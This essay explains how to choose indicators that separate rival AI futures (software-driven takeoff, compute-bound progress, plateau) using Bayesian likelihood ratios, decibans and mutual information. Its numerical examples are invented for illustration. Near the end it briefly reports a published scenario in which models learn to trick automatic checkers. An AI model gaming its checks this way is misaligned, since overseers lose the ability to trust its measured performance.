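# Choosing AI indicators that discriminate between rival scenarios

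## Scenarios, indicators and the idea of diagnosticity

Forecasters, governments and AI companies watch many quantities and events for what they imply about the future of artificial intelligence. These indicators include benchmark scores, chip sales, the price of using a model and the share of code that AI writes. An indicator helps show which future is coming only if its expected readings differ between the futures under consideration, however accurate and up to date it is. Analysts call the degree of that difference diagnosticity.

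A new benchmark record usually has very little diagnosticity. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks run by the research group Epoch AI. The previous high was 169, and that month's *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) called the jump notable. But a person who expects AI to remake the world by 2028 and a person who expects decades of steady improvement would both have expected a new record at about that time, because records are routine. Epoch AI counted thirteen models that set one between September 2024 and June 2026, or one every seven or eight weeks.

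Capability per unit of computing power is a different matter. Suppose researchers established that AI companies were getting far more out of each chip than a year earlier, and that this gain was itself speeding up. That is what one would expect if AI were taking over the work of improving AI. It is not what one would expect if progress came mainly from larger data centres, and still less if progress were running out. (A slow, steady gain would fit more than one future, since methods improve in most of them. The speeding-up is the informative part.)

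### Three scenarios and a remainder

Computing power (compute) and better methods are the two inputs that matter most here. The scenarios below differ in which of them drives progress and in what hinders it.

In a software-driven takeoff, AI automates AI research, and progress accelerates without a matching acceleration in computing hardware. A better model devises better training methods and runs the experiments, and these methods produce a still better model on the same chips, which completes the next round faster. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, describes the strong version, in which full automation of AI research leads to vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology hardly changes. This loop could slow down because improvements get harder to find once the easy ones are gone, and because experiments need chips, whose number grows slowly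 from month to month. An outsider would see models improving faster than hardware growth could explain.

However, much of the loop would run out of public view. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

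Under compute-bound gradual progress, capability keeps rising at a pace set mainly by the growth of computing power. Companies buy more chips, build more data centres and train larger models. Methods also improve, but this depends on compute, partly because many innovations bring gains only at scale. Tom Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which one design might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If that dependence is strong, even a tireless AI researcher with a fixed stock of chips will soon struggle to find further gains. Davidson thinks this slowing effect is real but probably small, and that its size depends on how companies measure their own progress. Anyone who expects compute-bound progress has to think the effect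 is large, or that something else makes research depend on hardware.

In the compute-bound scenario, progress is limited by money, chip production and electricity, which outsiders can track fairly well. They would see capability growth speed up and slow down roughly in step with the hardware. Cotra also describes a slower kind of takeoff, in which the feedback loop is complete only once AI also automates the physical production that AI depends on. For some time this could look like compute-bound progress, although changes in physical industry would appear before a fully automated scientist.

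A plateau is a future in which frontier capability stops rising materially for years although investment and effort continue. Returns to every input shrink at once, so larger training runs add little and researchers, human or artificial, find few methods that help. Investment must continue because a stall that followed a funding collapse would not be evidence about the limits of the technology. An outsider would see spending go on while records improved only slightly or not at all. Few people defend a plateau in this strict form. The nearest position in Cotra's essay is the weaker forecast that there will be no takeoff, held by sceptics who think that automating science will speed it up only modestly, or will merely maintain a pace that would otherwise have slowed.

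None of the three scenarios covers a treaty that halts large training runs, a war that destroys chip factories, or a mechanism nobody has thought of. The probability of such futures goes to the residual scenario, "none of the above". Without it, an indicator reading that fits all three scenarios badly would still raise the probability of whichever one it fits least badly.

### What there is to measure

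Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. According to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, it doubles about every five months for notable models. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 5.3 a year. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) was still citing the Index's figure in September 2026.

Research compute is the computing power a company uses for experiments, rather than for final training runs or serving customers. It comes from the world's stock of AI chips, so the growth of that stock limits how fast the industry as a whole can increase it. Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the stock's total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates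 that new additions have grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at that rate, the growth rate of the whole stock will fall towards it. The compute used in training runs also can't grow fivefold a year indefinitely while the stock grows threefold, unless each run lasts longer or uses a rising share of the chips.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that yields the same capability from less computing power, or more capability from the same amount. It matters most for separating the scenarios and is the hardest quantity to measure from outside AI companies. Davidson asks these companies to publish the measurements that would show whether a software-only explosion is possible. Price is a public proxy. In the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Elliot Stewart (2026) reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster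 than the equivalent price did for any earlier transformative technology. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers cut their margins.

Effective compute combines the two inputs. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute is the product of training compute and efficiency, so different combinations of the two can produce the same growth. For example, effective compute would grow about sixteenfold in a year if training compute kept to its recent 5.3-fold growth and efficiency tripled. It would grow by the same amount if training compute grew 2.5-fold and efficiency 6.4-fold. (The efficiency figures are made up.) The resulting models could be equally capable, but the first case looks like compute-bound progress and the second looks a good deal more like the start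 of a takeoff. Tracking only what models can do therefore cannot show how much of the growth came from training compute and how much from efficiency.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR proposed measuring what models can do by their time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for the tasks that a model completes at a set success rate, usually 50%. METR published its latest readings on 20 November 2026 in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Hamza Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now manage tasks of about one working week and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

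Individual readings are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model was solving nearly everything in the test, so the test could not distinguish good models from better ones.

Capability indices avoid this problem by pooling many tests. According to Epoch AI, its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts scores from different benchmarks on one scale, so that models remain comparable after any single benchmark tops out. The units mean little in themselves. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Fable 5.2 has the current high of 174. Since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared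 with 6 for models without that feature. Extending the trend to mid-November 2026 gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval whose upper end is about 174. Fable 5.2 is therefore at the edge of that interval, and Bogaart and colleagues rightly treat it as one data point.

A model with a high score can also perform weakly on a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) found that neither of the index's top two models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

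### Confirming and discriminating

Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency, gave the classic statement of the problem in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). In his medical analogy, a high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence about which illness the patient has, because so many illnesses cause one. Heuer calls evidence diagnostic when it changes a judgement about the relative likelihood of the hypotheses, and evidence that fits all of them may have no diagnostic value.

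Heuer thought that analysts predictably go wrong by starting from the answer they favour and looking for evidence that fits it. They find plenty and stop, but most of it would fit the rival answers too.

An indicator confirms a scenario if one would expect its reading were that scenario true. It also discriminates if one would not expect that reading under a rival scenario. The difference is easy to overlook because checking for confirmation requires considering only one scenario, while checking for discrimination requires at least two. For example, someone who believes in a software-driven takeoff can cite the ECI record, the one-week time horizon and the large number of new chips. One would expect all three in a takeoff, but also if progress were compute-bound.

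| Reading | Software-driven takeoff | Compute-bound gradual progress | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new ECI record within a year | Expected | Expected | Possible, by a small margin |
| World stock of AI chips still growing | Expected | Expected | Expected while investment lasts |
| Capability per unit of compute rising at an accelerating rate | Expected | Not expected | Not expected |
| Capability growth slowing when compute growth slows | Not expected | Expected | Not expected, since there is little growth to slow |
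| No material gain for years despite continued spending | Not expected | Not expected | Expected |

The indicators in the top two rows confirm a scenario, but only those in the lower three discriminate between scenarios. "Expected" and "not expected" are crude ratings. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a reading under one scenario divided by its probability under another, quantifies the difference. Heuer's own procedure, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), sets out the ratings in a fuller matrix.

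Acceleration in the index is not enough by itself to indicate a takeoff, because a new training technique can also cause it without AI having automated much research. Epoch AI dates a 90% speed-up in the growth of the best score to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a heavier use of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. A faster index counts as evidence for a takeoff only alongside evidence that growth in compute did not also speed up, and some evidence of who or what found the new methods.

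Readings of the same indicator can differ in diagnosticity. A new record hardly helps to discriminate between the scenarios, but several years without one would help a great deal. Heuer points out that analysts notice what happens and overlook what should have happened but did not. It therefore helps to turn an indicator into a signpost, which is a stated reading with a threshold and a date that counts for one scenario against another. "The best ECI score on 31 December 2027 is below 178" would be a signpost for a plateau, since the present trend reaches about 184 on that day. It would be only modest evidence, because GPT-4 held the top of the index for nearly a year from March 2023 before progress resumed.

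### What turns on the answer

Cotra argues that disagreement about the speed of takeoff underlies many policy disputes. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the first country to get there may be able to impose its will on the rest, and slowing down to absorb the shock seems sensible. If AI only helps to sustain the usual rate of economic growth, neither conclusion follows. The choice of policy instrument also depends on the scenario. If compute limits progress, whoever controls the supply of new chips can influence its pace. In a software-driven takeoff, the chips already installed may be enough, so oversight has to reach research inside companies. In a plateau, emergency measures of either kind would be very burdensome while preventing little harm.

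Waiting until the answer is certain does more harm in some scenarios than in others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), notes that some credible forecasters expect artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most economically valuable work) within one to four years. If they are right, events could overtake much of the preparation that the report recommends. If the current trend holds, a government that takes a year to respond to the November time horizon will face models that can handle ten weeks of work instead of one. Defence planners prepare for a war without waiting for agreement on its odds, and Sarma and colleagues want AI policy to work the same way. They make exceptions for some policies, such as workforce policy, which can wait until effects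 are visible in the labour market.

As a remedy, they propose fixing two triggers in advance. The first is AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own, and the second is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They intend the triggers as reasons to drop the assumption that advanced AI is far off, and either would be a good one. The software trigger is weak at distinguishing a takeoff from compute-bound progress, because a one-week horizon that doubles every 3.6 months reaches two weeks by spring 2027 if the present trend merely continues. The automation trigger distinguishes them better, but AI could do most of the research while chip supply still determined the rate of progress.

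## Likelihood ratios as the measure of an indicator's value

"Expected" and "not expected" are too coarse to show how far a reading should change anyone's mind. Bayes' theorem gives the exact amount. For a scenario S and a reading E:

P(S given E) = P(S) × P(E given S) / P(E)

P(S) is the prior, the probability of the scenario before the reading, and P(S given E) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. P(E given S) is the likelihood, which is how probable the reading would be if S were true. P(E), the overall probability of the reading, is awkward to work out because it depends on every scenario at once. But it is the same for all of them, so it cancels when one divides the theorem for one scenario by the theorem for another:

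P(takeoff given E) / P(compute-bound given E) = [P(takeoff) / P(compute-bound)] × [P(E given takeoff) / P(E given compute-bound)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so the reading affects the odds only through that ratio. Jack Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, describes tests of this formula at the CIA, in which analysts supplied only the ratios and a machine did the rest of the calculation. Zlotnick treats the ratio as the diagnosticity of a piece of evidence. If foreign troops are twice as likely to move to a border when war is imminent as when it isn't, the ratio is 2, and seeing them move doubles the odds that war is imminent.

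The formula is harder to apply to events that affect whether a scenario happens. Zlotnick's example is President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against placing missiles in Cuba. An analyst applying the formula mechanically might reason that Kennedy was more likely to give such warnings if missiles were on their way, and so raise the odds of missiles, even though the warnings were meant to deter them. A government's decision to pay for huge new data centres would raise the same problem, since it would help cause compute-bound progress. Zlotnick suggests imagining even odds before the event and estimating the odds after it, which would then equal the likelihood ratio.

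### Two indicators worked through

Suppose someone gives software-driven takeoff a prior of 30%, compute-bound gradual progress 50% and plateau 20%, ignoring the residual scenario for simplicity. Indicator A is whether the capability gain not explained by compute growth is rising. Indicator B is whether any well-known benchmark has a new record this quarter. The likelihoods below are invented. Real ones would come from expert forecasts or models of AI progress.

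| Reading | Likelihood: takeoff | Likelihood: compute-bound | Likelihood: plateau | Posterior: takeoff | Posterior: compute-bound | Posterior: plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rising | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 69% | 29% | 3% |
| A: not rising | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 9% | 62% | 29% |
| B: new record | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 32% | 51% | 17% |
| B: no record | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 5% | 26% | 69% |

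The first row of posteriors comes from multiplying each prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.24, 0.10 and 0.01. These sum to 0.35, and dividing each by 0.35 gives about 69%, 29% and 3% (they add up to 101% because of rounding).

A new record is 99% likely in a takeoff, but seeing one raises the probability of takeoff only from 30% to 32%. Nicholas Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* gives a similar example from a CIA project that tracked the risk of war in the Middle East. An Israeli minister says the country's economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks this remark is 99% likely if Israel is planning to attack Syria and 80% likely if it isn't, so the probability of an attack rises only from 10% to 12%.

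### A ratio for each pair

With three scenarios, every reading has three likelihood ratios. A ratio of 1 means that the reading does nothing to separate the pair.

| Reading | Takeoff over compute-bound | Takeoff over plateau | Compute-bound over plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: rising | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| A: not rising | 1/4 | 1/4.8 | 1/1.2 |
| B: new record | 1.02 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| B: no record | 1/3 | 1/20 | 1/6.7 |

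If A is not rising, that counts at least 4 to 1 against takeoff relative to each rival scenario. But it barely helps distinguish compute-bound progress from a plateau, so someone who had already ruled out takeoff would learn almost nothing from it.

*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic* (Pope and Jøsang, 2005) describes software that scores an indicator's diagnosticity for any subset of hypotheses. In one example, an indicator separates the first hypothesis perfectly from each of two others (a score of 1.0) but separates those two from each other poorly (0.3).

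A likelihood ratio can instead compare takeoff with the other two scenarios combined. For a rising A, that ratio is about 5.1. Unlike a ratio between two single scenarios, it depends on how the other 70% of the prior is divided between compute-bound progress and plateau, so two people who agree completely about the indicator could get different ratios.

The absence of a reading has its own likelihood ratio, which can be much further from 1 than the ratio for its presence. A new record has a ratio of only 1.24 for takeoff over plateau, whereas a quarter without one has a ratio of 20 for plateau over takeoff. Pope and Jøsang make the same point about Heuer's example of a patient with a fever, noting that the lack of a fever may narrow down the illness more than a fever does.

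If a sign's presence favours takeoff over compute-bound progress, its absence must favour compute-bound progress, because the probabilities of presence and absence sum to 1 in each scenario. So a rising A and a flat A cannot both count in favour of takeoff.

Schweitzer's project sometimes asked analysts to also rate how likely it was, under each hypothesis, that only the listed events would occur and be seen. The aim was to keep them from overlooking the absence of other events.

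A missing measurement needs a separate likelihood ratio from a negative one. If AI companies stopped publishing the data behind A, outsiders would not know whether the gain was rising. The relevant ratio would then be that of companies stopping publication, which would favour takeoff only if they would be more secretive in a takeoff than in the other scenarios. That seems plausible but is hard to quantify.

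### Weight of evidence

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

I. J. Good gives the last term that name in *Weight of Evidence*. He worked with Alan Turing on breaking German naval ciphers during the Second World War, and the codebreakers measured weights in decibans. A weight in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so a ratio of 10 is 10 decibans and a ratio of 2 is about 3. Good thought that one deciban, a ratio of roughly 5 to 4, was about the smallest weight that human judgement can perceive.

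If A is rising, the weight of evidence is 6.0 decibans for takeoff over compute-bound progress and 12.0 for takeoff over plateau. A new record has weights of 0.09 and 0.9 for the same comparisons. By Good's standard, the record's weights are all too small for anyone to perceive. Together, the two readings have a weight of 12.0 + 0.9, or about 13 decibans, for takeoff over plateau, which is a likelihood ratio of almost 20. Adding the weights requires the two readings to be independent within each scenario.

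### What an indicator is worth before anyone reads it

The ratios above are for readings already observed. A person deciding which indicators to monitor doesn't have the readings yet, and so needs an average over the possible readings. *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) distinguishes the information in an observation from the information in the experiment that produces it. An experiment is totally uninformative if its results have the same probabilities under every hypothesis.

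The expected weight of evidence is one such average. Suppose takeoff is true. A will then be rising with probability 0.8, which gives 6.0 decibans for takeoff over compute-bound progress, and not rising with probability 0.2, which gives 6.0 decibans the other way:

0.8 × 6.0 + 0.2 × (−6.0) = 3.6 decibans

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In general, for a true scenario S and a rival R, it is the sum over all possible readings e of

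P(e given S) × log [P(e given S) / P(e given R)]

I. J. Good credits Turing with pointing out in 1941 that the expected weight of evidence in favour of the true hypothesis is never negative. It is zero only if every possible reading of the indicator has a likelihood ratio of 1.

| True scenario | Rival | Expected weight of A (decibans) | Expected weight of B (decibans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | Compute-bound | 3.6 | 0.04 |
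| Takeoff | Plateau | 8.3 | 0.8 |
| Compute-bound | Takeoff | 3.6 | 0.06 |
| Compute-bound | Plateau | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Plateau | Takeoff | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| Plateau | Compute-bound | 0.4 | 1.0 |

A is far better than B at separating takeoff from the other scenarios. But if the world is really in a plateau, B does more than A to distinguish the plateau from compute-bound progress, because an occasional quarter passes without a record. I would not have guessed this from the posteriors alone.

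The weight of evidence can also vary widely around its average. Good considers evidence whose weight follows a normal curve with a mean of 16 decibans, a likelihood ratio of 40 in favour of the true hypothesis. Such evidence still has a one-in-six chance of giving a ratio below 2.5, and about one chance in 740 of favouring the false hypothesis by more than 100 to 1. Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, calls the theorem behind these figures "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics". A single modest indicator is more likely to mislead. If progress is compute-bound, A still has a one-in-five chance of rising, and it will then count 4 to 1 for takeoff.

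Mutual information gives one number for how much an indicator is expected to reduce uncertainty across all three scenarios. Entropy measures that uncertainty in bits, as the sum of −p × log₂ p over the scenarios. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and the priors of 30%, 50% and 20% have 1.49 bits. Entropy falls to 1.04 bits if A is rising and to 1.27 if it is not. Those readings have overall probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65, so the expected entropy after reading A is 1.19 bits. The expected reduction of 0.30 bits is the mutual information between A and the scenarios. For B it is only 0.05 bits.

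Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a measure of this kind for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. The measure depends on the prior, so an indicator's value changes as beliefs change. It also does not account for the stakes, so a government that mainly wants early warning of a takeoff should care more about the expected weights for the pairs that include takeoff.

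### Continuous readings and thresholds

A is a yes-or-no version of a quantity that researchers would measure on a scale. Suppose that estimates of the change in the left-over gain follow a normal curve in each scenario, with the same spread but different averages. To match the example's likelihoods, the average must be 0.84 standard deviations above the threshold in a takeoff, 0.84 below it under compute-bound progress and 1.64 below it in a plateau.

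The likelihood ratio for an exact reading is the height of one curve at that point divided by the height of the other. The ratio for takeoff over compute-bound progress is 1.2 for a reading 0.1 standard deviations above the threshold and 29 for a reading two standard deviations above it. The yes-or-no version gives both readings a ratio of 4, which greatly overstates the first and understates the second. If takeoff is true, the expected weight of evidence is 6.2 decibans from the exact reading and 3.6 from the yes-or-no version, a loss of about 40%.

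Reducing an exact reading to a yes or no usually loses some information. Anyone who has the exact reading can work out the yes-or-no version, so by Ginebra's criteria the yes-or-no version can never be more informative. *Checking assumptions*, a paper on measuring sex and gender in health research, gives a case in which splitting a variable at its median loses as much statistical power as discarding 36% of the data.

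The position of the threshold also affects how well the indicator separates each pair of scenarios. Lowering it to halfway between the compute-bound and plateau averages would raise the expected weight for compute-bound progress over plateau from 0.6 to 0.9 decibans, but the expected weight for takeoff over compute-bound progress would fall from 3.6 to 1.5.

Signposts still need thresholds, because a vague prediction is easy to reinterpret later. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* distinguishes cutpoints fixed in advance from those researchers pick after trying several on the data. A forecaster can fix the threshold beforehand and also use the exact reading to update the odds.

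### Measurement error

Measurement errors pull likelihood ratios towards 1. Suppose the published version of A is wrong 20% of the time, whether or not A is actually rising. The probability of a published "rising" is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68, in a takeoff, 0.32 under compute-bound progress and 0.23 in a plateau. The ratio for takeoff over compute-bound progress drops from 4 to 2.1, and for takeoff over plateau from 16 to 3.0. A published "rising" would now raise the probability of takeoff from 30% to only 50%.

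Measurement error reduces high likelihood ratios the most. With a 20% error rate in both directions, no ratio can exceed 0.8/0.2, or 4, even for a sign that would be conclusive if measured perfectly. This matters for A because it depends on whether the left-over gain is growing, and that gain is the difference between uncertain estimates of capability growth and of compute's contribution.

Zlotnick also notes that analysts judge a report's reliability partly by whether they believe its content. Those who thought the Soviet Union would never be foolish enough to ship missiles to Cuba distrusted refugees who claimed to have seen them. Someone who doubts that a takeoff is possible may likewise dismiss a rising A as a measurement error. Estimating the error rate before the reading arrives makes the reading harder to dismiss in this way.

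### Counting the same evidence twice

Weights add without adjustment only when readings are independent within each scenario. Otherwise, the second reading needs a ratio that takes the first as given:

ratio for E₁ and E₂ together = ratio for E₁ × [P(E₂ given E₁ and takeoff) / P(E₂ given E₁ and compute-bound)]

Suppose a second institute also finds that A is rising, but uses mostly the same benchmark scores and compute estimates as the first. A careless analyst again multiplies the odds of takeoff over compute-bound progress by 4, and the odds of takeoff over plateau by 16. The probability of takeoff rises from 69% to 90%, and a third such report would raise it to 97%.

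But once the first institute has reported a rise, the second will probably report one too, whatever the scenario. If the probability of this is 0.95 in a takeoff and 0.90 in the other two scenarios, the second ratio is only 1.06, and the probability of takeoff rises from 69% to 70%. If the second report just repeats the first, the ratio is exactly 1. In Schweitzer's project, analysts who thought two items overlapped were to rate only one of them.

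Double counting can also happen through the prior. Pope and Jøsang warn against using evidence to set the starting probabilities and then entering it again as a reading. If a forecaster arrived at 30% for takeoff partly because of the recent acceleration in benchmark scores, updating on that acceleration again would count it twice.

Dependence can be harder to spot when it exists under only one of the scenarios. Zlotnick imagines a large country that threatens a small neighbour for weeks and then moves troops to the border. After those threats, "no invasion" is believable only if the large country is applying extreme pressure, and in that case troop movements are nearly as likely as they are before an invasion. Their likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, even though they look like strong evidence of a coming invasion. Something similar could happen with A. After one surprising rise, a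 defender of compute-bound progress might conclude that a new training technique is temporarily boosting results. Further rises over the next few months would then be much less surprising under compute-bound progress than the first, so they should get lower ratios.

### If the probabilities are guesses

One objection is that nobody knows whether the likelihood of a rising A under compute-bound progress is 0.2 or 0.4, so the calculation seems more precise than it is. Zlotnick replies that analysts disagree just as much when they use words, and that hiding the disagreement doesn't make it less serious. Schweitzer adds that numbers can help people see which items of evidence they disagree about, but that analysts need constant reminders that the numbers are approximate. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows that the results are reliable enough to use, which depends on how much the results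 change when the inputs are wrong.

The table shows what happens if the leading scenario's ratios over both rivals are really half or double the estimates.

| Reading and scenario | Ratios halved | As estimated | Ratios doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rising: probability of takeoff | 52% | 69% | 81% |
| No record: probability of plateau | 53% | 69% | 82% |
| New record: probability of takeoff | 19% | 32% | 48% |

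An error of a factor of two would change the 69% figure for takeoff, but a rising A would still make takeoff the most likely scenario. Likewise, a quarter without a record would still make a plateau the most likely scenario. A new record, however, could leave the probability of takeoff either above or below its 30% prior. In general, an error of a factor of two cannot reverse the direction of an update when the likelihood ratio is above 2 or below 1/2.

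The ranking of the two indicators also stays the same. If the likelihoods of a rising A under compute-bound progress and plateau are twice the estimates, A's mutual information falls from 0.30 to 0.20 bits. If a plateau has a 40% rather than a 20% chance of a quarter without a record, B's mutual information rises to 0.15 bits, which is still lower than A's.

A different prior can matter more than either error. Someone who starts with takeoff at 10%, and keeps the other scenarios in the same proportions to each other, reaches only 36% after seeing A rise. They can accept every likelihood in the example and still think takeoff is probably not happening.

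If an analyst assigns a reading a likelihood of zero in a plateau and it then occurs, the probability of a plateau becomes zero and no later evidence can raise it. Schweitzer recommends replacing any zero likelihood with a very small number.

Errors also build up over several indicators. Five independent readings with true ratios of 2 have a combined ratio of 32, but an analyst who puts each at 4 will get 1,024. If the errors are random and independent, they partly cancel. Good suggests treating each uncertain weight as normally distributed, which makes the weights easy to add. If each of five weights has a standard deviation of 3 decibans (a factor of two), the standard deviation of their sum is about 6.7 decibans (a factor of 4.7). But an analyst who tends to overrate evidence for takeoff will probably do so all five times, and the errors will then not be independent.

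## Incomplete and overlapping scenario sets

The checks above vary the numbers but keep the list of scenarios fixed. The list can also be wrong, and a likelihood ratio can't show this because it compares only the scenarios on the list. If the true future is missing, the evidence favors whichever listed scenario most resembles that future.

### What one missing scenario does

AI could improve rapidly, but only on tasks whose results software can check. Software can test whether a program runs or a proof is valid, so developers can let a model make huge numbers of attempts and reward the successful ones. There is no such test for whether a negotiation went well or a research question was worth asking. In this scenario, coding and mathematics scores would rise faster than compute growth can explain, much as in a takeoff, but AI would not take over AI research, because that involves a lot of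 judgement that software can't check.

Give this scenario a prior of 20% and scale the other three down in proportion. Indicator A, whether the capability gain not explained by compute growth is rising, has a likelihood of 0.8 in the new scenario, the same as in a takeoff. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Scenario | Prior | Likelihood of a rising A | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Posterior with three scenarios |
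|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | 24% | 0.80 | 0.192 | 44% | 69% |
| Compute-bound | 40% | 0.20 | 0.080 | 18% | 29% |
| Plateau | 16% | 0.05 | 0.008 | 2% | 3% |
| Checkable tasks only | 20% | 0.80 | 0.160 | 36% | not listed |

If indicator A rises, the probability of takeoff now goes to 44% instead of 69%, and that of the new scenario goes to 36%. The original likelihoods have not changed, and the likelihood ratio for takeoff over compute-bound progress is still 4. So an analyst who omits the new scenario could get every number right for the three listed scenarios and still overestimate the probability of takeoff by 25 percentage points.

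More readings of the same kind make this worse. With only three scenarios, repeated independent rises in A push the probability of takeoff towards 100%, but once the fourth is included, A alone can never raise it past 55%, because A is equally likely to rise under takeoff and the new scenario. In general, an analyst who collects many independent readings becomes almost sure of the listed scenario with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true future, even if it is a poor match.

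Adding the scenario also helps identify which indicator to look for. Indicator C might be whether models improve as fast on tasks that only people can judge as on tasks that a program can check. Suppose the probability of a "yes" is 0.7 in a takeoff, 0.5 under compute-bound progress, 0.3 in a plateau and 0.1 in the new scenario. After a rise in A, a "yes" raises the probability of takeoff from 44% to 70%. A "no" lowers it to 23% and raises the probability of the new scenario to 58%. With only the original three scenarios, C would have looked hardly worth collecting, because a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of just 1.4 for takeoff over compute-bound progress.

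Published scenario sets include versions of this future but treat it as a kind of stall. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026), a paper for the OECD, describes "AI as a narrow tool", in which models get better at coding and mathematics but the gains do not generalise. The Plateau scenario in *The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), is similar. Developers train models against automatic checkers, but each field needs its own checker, and models learn to trick the checkers. An analyst who mainly watched mathematics and coding scores could read the same future as a takeoff.

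### What the published sets allow an indicator to show

A set of scenarios is exclusive if no future belongs to two of them, and exhaustive if every future belongs to at least one. The calculations above need both properties. Most published sets have neither, which is reasonable given their purpose. A government testing a policy against varied futures, for example, doesn't need either.

Hobbs and colleagues order their four trajectories by speed, with progress stalling, slowing, continuing or accelerating. They assign no probabilities and do not present the set as exhaustive. The time horizon suits this set well. It keeps doubling at the current rate if progress continues, while each doubling takes 30% longer than the last if progress slows and 10% less time if it accelerates. But each trajectory can have several causes. Acceleration could come from larger training runs, new methods, AI coding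 assistants or all three, so a shrinking doubling time would not distinguish a software-driven takeoff from a surge in hardware. A stall could come from technical limits, a drop in investment or deliberate policy.

Scenarios that describe a level of capability in a given year can also go out of date. The stall trajectory has models completing four-hour software tasks in 2030, twice the length they could manage when Hobbs and colleagues made the estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, the month they published it, and even the low end of its estimated range was above four hours. That rules out a stall at the stated level, but not a plateau that begins in 2027 at a much higher level.

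The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) groups five scenarios into three trajectories. Progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates in Take-Off. A capability test can separate the trajectories but not the scenarios within them. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both get the lowest capability score, but progress in Slow Burn is limited by compute, current model designs and specialised data, while in Open Frontier a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Data on chip shipments would help tell these two apart. Even the lowest score means AI that is substantially more capable than in 2026, so the set has no true plateau. Years without a new record would therefore count as evidence for the two slow scenarios only because no other scenario in the set fits better.

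The Government Office for Science treats how likely its scenarios are as out of scope. It also warns that they are not mutually exclusive, since the real future will contain elements of each and could move from one to another. This overlap is a problem for early warning, which it lists among the scenarios' uses. Suppose that, in this report's scenarios, 10 of the 30 points for takeoff and 10 of the 50 for compute-bound progress belong to the same future, in which AI does most of the research but chip supply sets the pace. If A has a likelihood of 0.8 in that shared future and 0.2 in the rest of the compute-bound scenario, its likelihood under compute-bound progress as a whole is 0.32. The ratio for takeoff over compute-bound progress then falls from 4 to 2.5. The two priors also count the shared 10 points twice. Assigning the shared future to one scenario, or listing it separately, solves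 both problems.

CFG arranges its five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off) by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. Each scenario has two endings. CFG notes that both dimensions are loosely defined and that each scenario's position is approximate. The scenarios came from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. The answers can be combined in 512 ways, and CFG discarded the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. For example, it dropped the case where anyone can download powerful open-weight models but there is no large-scale misuse, because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because harmless release is unlikely. Within this set, the release of a powerful open model would therefore tend to count as evidence for misuse.

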